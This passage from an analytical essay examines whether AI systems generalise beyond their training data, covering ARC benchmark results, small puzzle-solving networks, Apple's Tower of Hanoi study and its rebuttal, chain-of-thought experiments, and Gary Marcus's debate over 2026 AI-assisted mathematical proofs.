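| Ordinary alphabet | Training on the task itself | Familiar letter order and similar puzzles in the pretraining text |
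| Reordered alphabet | Memory of the usual order | Whether a failure comes from the analogy or the counting |
| Symbols for letters | Memory of the letters as well | The same question about counting |
| Reordered alphabet, with code | Weak counting | Whether the model could manage without the tool |

The reply weakens the conclusion that these models could not make analogies, because GPT-4 had to find the relation before it could write code to apply it. But people managed without code, so Lewis and Melanie Mitchell's result still shows that the models were less robust than people. Both sides tested models that are now several generations old. Each solver learned the relation from a single example, so any success the models had depended heavily on pretraining.

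### Small networks trained on the puzzles

Researchers have to leave out pretraining to find out what a network can learn from a few in-domain examples. Several have done this on ARC with networks that are tiny by current standards.

CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu introduced in 2025, goes furthest. It has about 76,000 weights and no training set. For each puzzle it starts from random weights and trains only on that puzzle's own grids, with the test answer hidden. Training looks for a short description of the whole puzzle by reducing the sum of two costs:

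$$\text{total length} = \text{length of the code for the puzzle} + \text{length of the corrections}$$

In CompressARC, a network turns a code into grids, and corrections fix whatever it gets wrong. A code that captures the hidden rule can be short because the same rule produces every output grid. The network also produces the missing grid when it generates the others. CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

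Liao and Gu's system learned from fewer examples than any other described here, but its design helped a great deal. They built in several symmetries, so that if someone swaps two colours throughout a puzzle, or rotates every grid, the network's answer changes in the same way. They also included operations suited to grids, such as passing information along rows and columns. Jeff Mitchell and colleagues took the same approach on a smaller scale. In Liao and Gu's version, the designers supply general structure, and the network learns the particular rule from two or three examples.

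The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won first prize for papers in ARC Prize's 2025 competition. It has two layers with about 7 million weights, which it reuses at each step. It starts with a draft answer, then updates a set of internal notes and revises the draft, repeating these two steps up to sixteen times. ARC Prize (2025) considers such "refinement loops" the main theme of that year's work. The model scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

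The model trained from random weights on the public ARC puzzles and the 160 from ConceptARC, including the example pairs of the puzzles used in the test. Jolicoeur-Martineau made about a thousand altered copies of each puzzle by changing its colours, rotating or reflecting its grids and shifting their contents. In the test, the model solved many altered versions of a puzzle and chose its most common answers. The copies contain no new rules, but the network learns symmetries from them, as it does from the shuffled meanings in Lake and Baroni's practice languages.

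In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde got nearly the same scores, 44% and 7%, with a small transformer trained for an hour and a half on a single graphics card. Vakde trained it on the example pairs of both the training and the evaluation puzzles, and the network learned a separate set of numbers to identify each puzzle. Vakde notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles, which makes ARC-AGI-1 a test of recombining known concepts more than of forming new ones.

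Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. It scored more than four times as high as the Tiny Recursive Model, with about eleven times as many weights. We can't tell from the phrase "from scratch" how many puzzles it trained on.

These results count against the view that networks cannot learn abstract rules from small datasets. Not counting altered copies, a thousand puzzles with a few pairs each contain far fewer examples than the tens of thousands that Melanie Mitchell objected to. But she wanted systems to learn a concept from a few cases, and only CompressARC, which had the lowest score, works on one puzzle at a time.

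### Searching for a program

If designers supply so much of the structure, a network may not be necessary. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built AlexNot, a solver with no neural network. For each puzzle, it searches for a short program that turns the example inputs into the outputs. Like evolution, the search keeps the better programs, varies them and tries again. Hand-written pattern-matchers for basic concepts, such as counting and movement, guide the search.

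AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, more than the Tiny Recursive Model did, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Case and Danger put the cost at $0.000035 per puzzle. NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition, scored 24.03% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The comparison is rough because the two systems were tested on different sets of puzzles.

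Like CompressARC, AlexNot looks for a short description, but its answer is a program that people can read, so researchers can see which rule it used without relying on its own explanation. But preferring short programs does not guarantee finding the intended rule. In the worked puzzle, "keep the largest group" is about as short as "turn groups of fewer than three green".

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, and the combination scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. They take this as evidence that networks and symbolic programs do better together than apart, as Marcus has argued in defending hybrids. AlexNot needs no examples beyond those in the puzzle, but only because its designers wrote down the concepts in advance. Case and Danger don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

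### Scores at the end of 2026

Both of these systems soon fell far behind the best scores. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format as the original but leaves out puzzles that brute force can solve and usually combines two or more rules. Faisal reports that in December 2026 four teams passed 85% on its private puzzles. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, scored 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that the test ran offline on hidden puzzles, so the system could not have looked up the answers.

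ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small games. The player gets no examples and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. This brings the test closer to the active exploration that Melanie Mitchell sees in children.

| Version | Format | High score | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | A few grid pairs | Over 90% | GPT-5.2 Pro, 2025, and later models |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | A few grid pairs, with combined rules | 91.25% | Fields Model, 2026 |
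| ARC-AGI-3 (2026), standard setup | Games without instructions | 81.2% | Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026), provider's setup | Games without instructions | 100% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember between moves. In the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider's setup preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories so that it can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup in September 2026, at a cost of $26,000. With the provider's setup it reached 99.9%, according to an October 2026 report in EconoTimes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8% to 97.5%.

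OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. As with the image puzzles, a low score had partly measured something other than the ability to find rules. Melanie Mitchell distinguishes performance from competence, and a score can therefore understate a model's competence as well as overstate it.

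The 2026 scores contradict her expectation that language models would not solve such puzzles, but they don't meet her standard of learning from a few cases. The leading companies' models have trained on enormous amounts of text, and GPT-5.2's trouble with unfamiliar symbols suggests that at least some of them have also trained on ARC puzzles. Beger and colleagues have not graded the rules that the newest models state, and these models may rely on shortcuts less often than o3 did. Comparing their stated rules with people's, on puzzles written in unfamiliar symbols, would test this more directly than another accuracy score.

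## Language models: Marcus's claim against puzzle tests and new mathematics

Marcus developed his argument on networks with a few dozen units and has since applied it to each new generation of language models. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he calls it the training distribution argument and writes that networks generalise within the kind of data they trained on but tend to break down outside it.

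In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus describes this weakness as trouble with outliers, inputs that differ a lot from the training examples. One of his examples is a driverless-car accident involving an overturned double trailer, which the car's system may never have seen in training. A human driver would know not to hit something that big. Long multiplications are outliers too, because no training set can contain them all.

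On this view, a language model should do well on familiar kinds of problems and make absurd mistakes on unusual ones. More data should help with particular cases but leave others uncovered. Marcus therefore considers it fantasy to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, before the outlier problem has a general solution.

This claim is looser than the one Marcus made in 1998, when he defined the training space exactly and used equations to show why the network failed. Being an outlier is a matter of degree, and he has no equation that links distance from the training data to failure in a transformer. Transformers also share weights across positions, and some contain circuits that handle a word by its role, so the 1998 derivation does not apply to them.

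The looser claim is also harder to test, because outsiders can't tell in advance which inputs are outliers when the training data are secret. If we infer from every failure that the input was an outlier, and from every success that the data contained something similar, no result can count against the claim.

### Failures that later models fixed

In January 2020 Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, got wrong. One prompt described two trophies on a table and the addition of one more, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. Later that year he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a similar list for GPT-3.

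In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander gave many of these prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 and reported the results in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. He also tried similar prompts of his own, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. A year later, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported another test.

| Prompts | Model that had failed | Newer model | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
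| 9 | GPT-2 | GPT-3, 2022 version | 5 to 7 |
| 6 | GPT-3 | GPT-3, 2022 version | 4.5, with half marks for one |
| 15 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | 15 |

Alexander argued that the listed failures were not evidence of a permanent limit, because the next model usually fixed them. He did not conclude that Marcus was wrong about intelligence.

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, accepted that the newer models were better and no longer failed on some of his examples. He maintained that general problems, such as poor reasoning about physical objects and other people, remained. Davis also pointed out that Alexander had retested only prompts that the old model got wrong, so he could not notice any that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. On the full set of questions, Davis found a much smaller improvement.

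Marcus offered a bet that he and Davis would find many failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined in a second post on Astral Codex Ten because he also expected them to find many failures. He objected that Marcus could not name any kind of reasoning problem that larger models would never solve. He had also asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions. She got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3, and nobody would conclude from her mistakes that she would never learn to reason.

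Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, complained that Alexander had described him as saying the failures "prove" that purely statistical AI is a dead end. Without the word "prove", his position is a forecast about what training on more text will achieve. Alexander answered with his own forecasts, including a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning.

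The retests show that the particular failures were temporary. But the bet would have settled little, since a determined critic can find failures in almost any system, including a person. A better test would be to choose a type of problem in advance, write new examples of it for each model, and compare the models' error rates with people's.

### Disks, boats and a collapse in accuracy

Researchers at Apple tried to measure how accuracy changes as a problem of one type grows. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles with fixed rules and adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, move the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then put the others back on top of it. If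 $M(n)$ is the number of moves, then

$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

This rule is global structure in Jeff Mitchell's sense, because the same few words determine every move for any number of disks.

The models were o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from early 2025. Like o3, they write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The Tower of Hanoi prompt stated the rules and gave one worked solution, for three disks. Any other information the models had about the puzzle came from training.

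All the models solved small puzzles and failed completely on large ones. Claude solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. By Marcus's reading of the results, it solved fewer than 80% of the seven-disk puzzles and practically none with eight. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size.

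*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, disputed the interpretation. At roughly ten tokens per move, a complete answer for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Claude was allowed. One model had written that it was stopping to keep its answer short. The researchers had also marked models wrong on unsolvable versions of a river-crossing puzzle, with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three.

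Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, although there were too few trials for reliable figures. The models could therefore state the general rule, even if they could not write out thousands of moves themselves. But the program appears in many textbooks and websites, so the models may only have recalled it.

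Shojaee and colleagues responded with a revised version that dropped towers of more than 12 disks and the unsolvable crossings. The main result still held. The collapse at seven or eight disks comes far below the output limit, as Lawsen also acknowledged, and the models were already failing a crossing with three pairs that takes only 11 moves.

Occasional errors could cause a similar collapse in the Tower of Hanoi. Suppose a model gets 99.5% of its moves right, whatever the size of the tower, and never corrects an error.

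| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

This can't be the whole explanation, because it does not account for the 11-move river crossing or for Claude sometimes making its first error earlier in a 12-disk tower than in a 10-disk one. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them. That would fit Marcus's argument, but they could not check the training data. The Tower of Hanoi fits the argument less well, because solutions to it are so common.

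Marcus saw the study as strong support. In his first response he conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, but replied that AGI should combine human flexibility with a computer's reliability. That is a reasonable demand of a useful machine, but it differs from his 1998 argument, which depended on people succeeding where networks failed. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus held that the finding had survived the rebuttals, and he quoted a software engineer's description of language models as "decent solvers of already solved problems".

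The puzzle sizes at which these models failed are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra has completed the ARC-AGI-3 games, which also take many moves. That does not show how it would do on the Apple puzzles, but it makes it less likely that models are generally unable to carry out long sequences of moves.

### Chains of thought on unfamiliar tasks

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided the problem of secret training data by training language models from scratch on strings of letters. They used two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each task applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string as well as the answer.

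In the main comparison, the test used the letter-moving operation twice. The training tasks varied:

| Pairs of operations in training | Fully correct on "move, move" |
|---|---|
| "Move, move" itself | 100% |
| The other three pairs | 0.01% |
| "Replace, replace" only | 0% |

With three pairs in training, the model always produced the correct intermediate string but almost always gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues think such errors occur because the model imitates the most similar training pair.

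Another test reversed the order of the operations. Replacing the letters of APPLE and then moving the first one to the end gives CCYRN, and so does doing the two steps in the opposite order. A model trained on only one order and tested on the other always got the right answer but always wrote the wrong intermediate string, because its chain of thought still followed the training order.

The failure with three pairs is worse than we would expect from Marcus's 1998 argument. The moving operation had appeared in both places during training, so the missing pair lay inside the training space, where Marcus's own networks usually succeeded. But four pairs are very few for learning that operations combine freely. The ordinary transformer in Ma and colleagues' parity task also failed when one of four combinations was missing. In other experiments, more varied training tasks helped networks recombine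 known parts.

Here too, a little relevant data made a large difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model further on data that included new pairs, it learned them quickly even when they made up only about 0.015% of that data. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters so that the output had four.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem that limits the error on test data:

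$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the limit fails. $\Delta$ measures how far the test data differ from the training data, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no inputs in common. If every test input is new, $\Delta$ is 1 and the limit is at least $2B$, twice the largest possible loss, so the theorem neither rules out failure on new inputs nor predicts it.

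The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, but they mainly involve models trained on one narrow task. These models had between 62,000 and 3 billion weights. Zhao and colleagues also gave two pretrained models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, further training on the letter tasks and saw similar trends. Those results show what narrow further training can do to a pretrained model, but not how a leading model would handle the same instructions if someone simply explained them.

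### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics provide a different kind of evidence, because training data can't contain a solution that nobody has found. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. The model used an average of about three hours of computing per result. For 42% of the results, OpenAI included a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

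Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was found with the company's model Claude and consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes how independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. They also had to check that the code proved the right statement. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists this among the questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier for judging such a proof.

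These successes were part of a broader pattern. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined.

Most of the AI results are general proofs, not counterexamples. According to djbinder, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues give almost the same share, 21%, for OpenAI's release. A computer's ability to try many candidates until it finds one that disproves a general statement could therefore explain only a minority of the results.

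So it is no longer true that language models solve only problems that people have already solved. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) also credits OpenAI's papers with clever new ideas that mathematicians could put to further use once they understood them.

The results have less bearing on the 1998 claim. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis covers infinitely many cases, but that generality is a property of the theorem. The model that helped find the proof may have combined familiar steps in a new way. If each kind of step occurred in training, the whole proof lies inside the training space as Marcus defined it in 1998, however original it is. His later claim about outliers is more vulnerable to these results, because a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years is not a routine case.

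### Search, checkers and people

Nobody outside the companies can tell how far these proofs lie from the training data. Other parts of the process also contributed. A model can make many attempts, and a checker can reject the wrong ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that finds a proof once in a thousand attempts has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 3,000 attempts. Even that success rate requires a very good model, since random text would almost never contain a long proof. But a final success doesn't show how often the model failed, which matters for a claim about reliability.

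OpenAI's model produced results on about 9% of the problems it received, and those may have been the ones closest to known methods. This selection problem applies less to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a test. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky making this point, and adds that forecasters on Metaculus had recently expected a proof around 2035.

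People contributed too. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge describes an argument that combined two very different ideas and already worked in a simpler "toy" setting. He steered the work to the corresponding situation for the Riemann hypothesis. Claude then took over much of the invention and "far outpaced" him near the end. For example, it astonished Alpöge by proposing that the proof's chain of operations called theta lifts should be as long as the square root of the length of the sum being studied.

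Carrying an argument from one setting to another is the kind of analogy that Melanie Mitchell considers central to abstraction. Here a person chose the analogy, and the model worked out much of what was needed to make it hold.

### Marcus's answer to the proofs

The day after OpenAI's release, Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that the company had disclosed almost nothing about its method, failure rate or training data. He wrote that the system could be a step towards AGI, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that would not work outside mathematics. The complaint about training data is justified, and the lack of disclosure limits what anyone can conclude, including Marcus. The complaint about the failure rate is weaker, because the company gave the approximate number of problems it had tried. But it published its prompts for only ten results.

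Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave reasons for not reading too much into it. He argued that the AI could not have found the proof without an exceptional mathematician guiding it.

Alpöge's account supports him on this. So does an earlier attempt in 2026, when Anthropic had a research version of Claude work on the hypothesis. Claude built on mathematicians' ideas to find a new result on a related question, but Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported at the time that neither people nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself. The comparison is imperfect, since the model may have improved since then. However, guidance does not explain OpenAI's results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine article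 that Torres summarises.

Marcus also stressed the role of Lean and its library, mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over several years. He called Lean a symbolic AI system, which would make the proof a success for the kind of hybrid he has long recommended. This is a fair point about reliability, since a checker catches errors that a language model misses. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired 14 others. However, checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Mathlib supplied definitions and known theorems, but Alpöge and Claude still had to supply an argument that nobody had written down.

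Marcus's remarks about the proof's form were soon out of date. He said it was 250,000 pages long and called it "hardly elegant". *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later admitted the figure was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. On 25 November, three days after Marcus's post, a Lean version of 76,000 lines appeared, about 220 times shorter than the original. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer. Most of the original length was therefore unnecessary, which weakens Marcus's comparison with the brute force of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

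He also had not heard of any new techniques in the proof. Alpöge's statement describes some, including new ideas from Fourier analysis, but mathematicians will need time to work out how useful they are elsewhere.

Marcus's strongest point is that success in mathematics may not generalize, because a computer can check a mathematical answer with certainty and few questions in medicine or business can be checked that way. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checking would help mathematics more than other fields. Yudkowsky, who is far more alarmed by the proof, similarly expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test". Success in mathematics is therefore only weak evidence that the methods will work in fields without such tests, but it isn't evidence that they will fail there.

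### Results that would count against the claim

Marcus has named one result that would change his mind. If language models without symbolic parts ever became good at understanding the physical and psychological world, he wrote in his reply to Alexander, "I can retire." But in 1998 he classed a network that slides along a number as a symbolic algorithm in disguise, and he can class a language model with a proof checker as a hybrid. He could then count both a model's success with a tool and its failure without one as support for his view. A fair test would have to specify the allowed tools in advance.

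OpenAI could make one test of Marcus's claim possible, without training anything new, by publishing all 4,000 or so problems with their outcomes. Mathematicians who did not know the outcomes could rate how far each problem lies from existing methods. If Marcus is right, success should fall steeply with distance, even among problems that experts consider equally difficult. If it did not, he could no longer explain the successes by their closeness to known cases.

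A more direct test would follow the same logic as the test with even and odd numbers. Researchers would train a language model on a published collection of text from which they had removed every use of some operation or relation. They would then explain that operation or relation to the model with a few examples and test it on new cases, without a checker, a search over many attempts or a person to guide it. People who had never seen the operation or relation would take the same test. If the model matched them across many different operations, that would be strong evidence against Marcus's claim about language models. It would not show how much training on the rest of the text had helped the model learn new operations.
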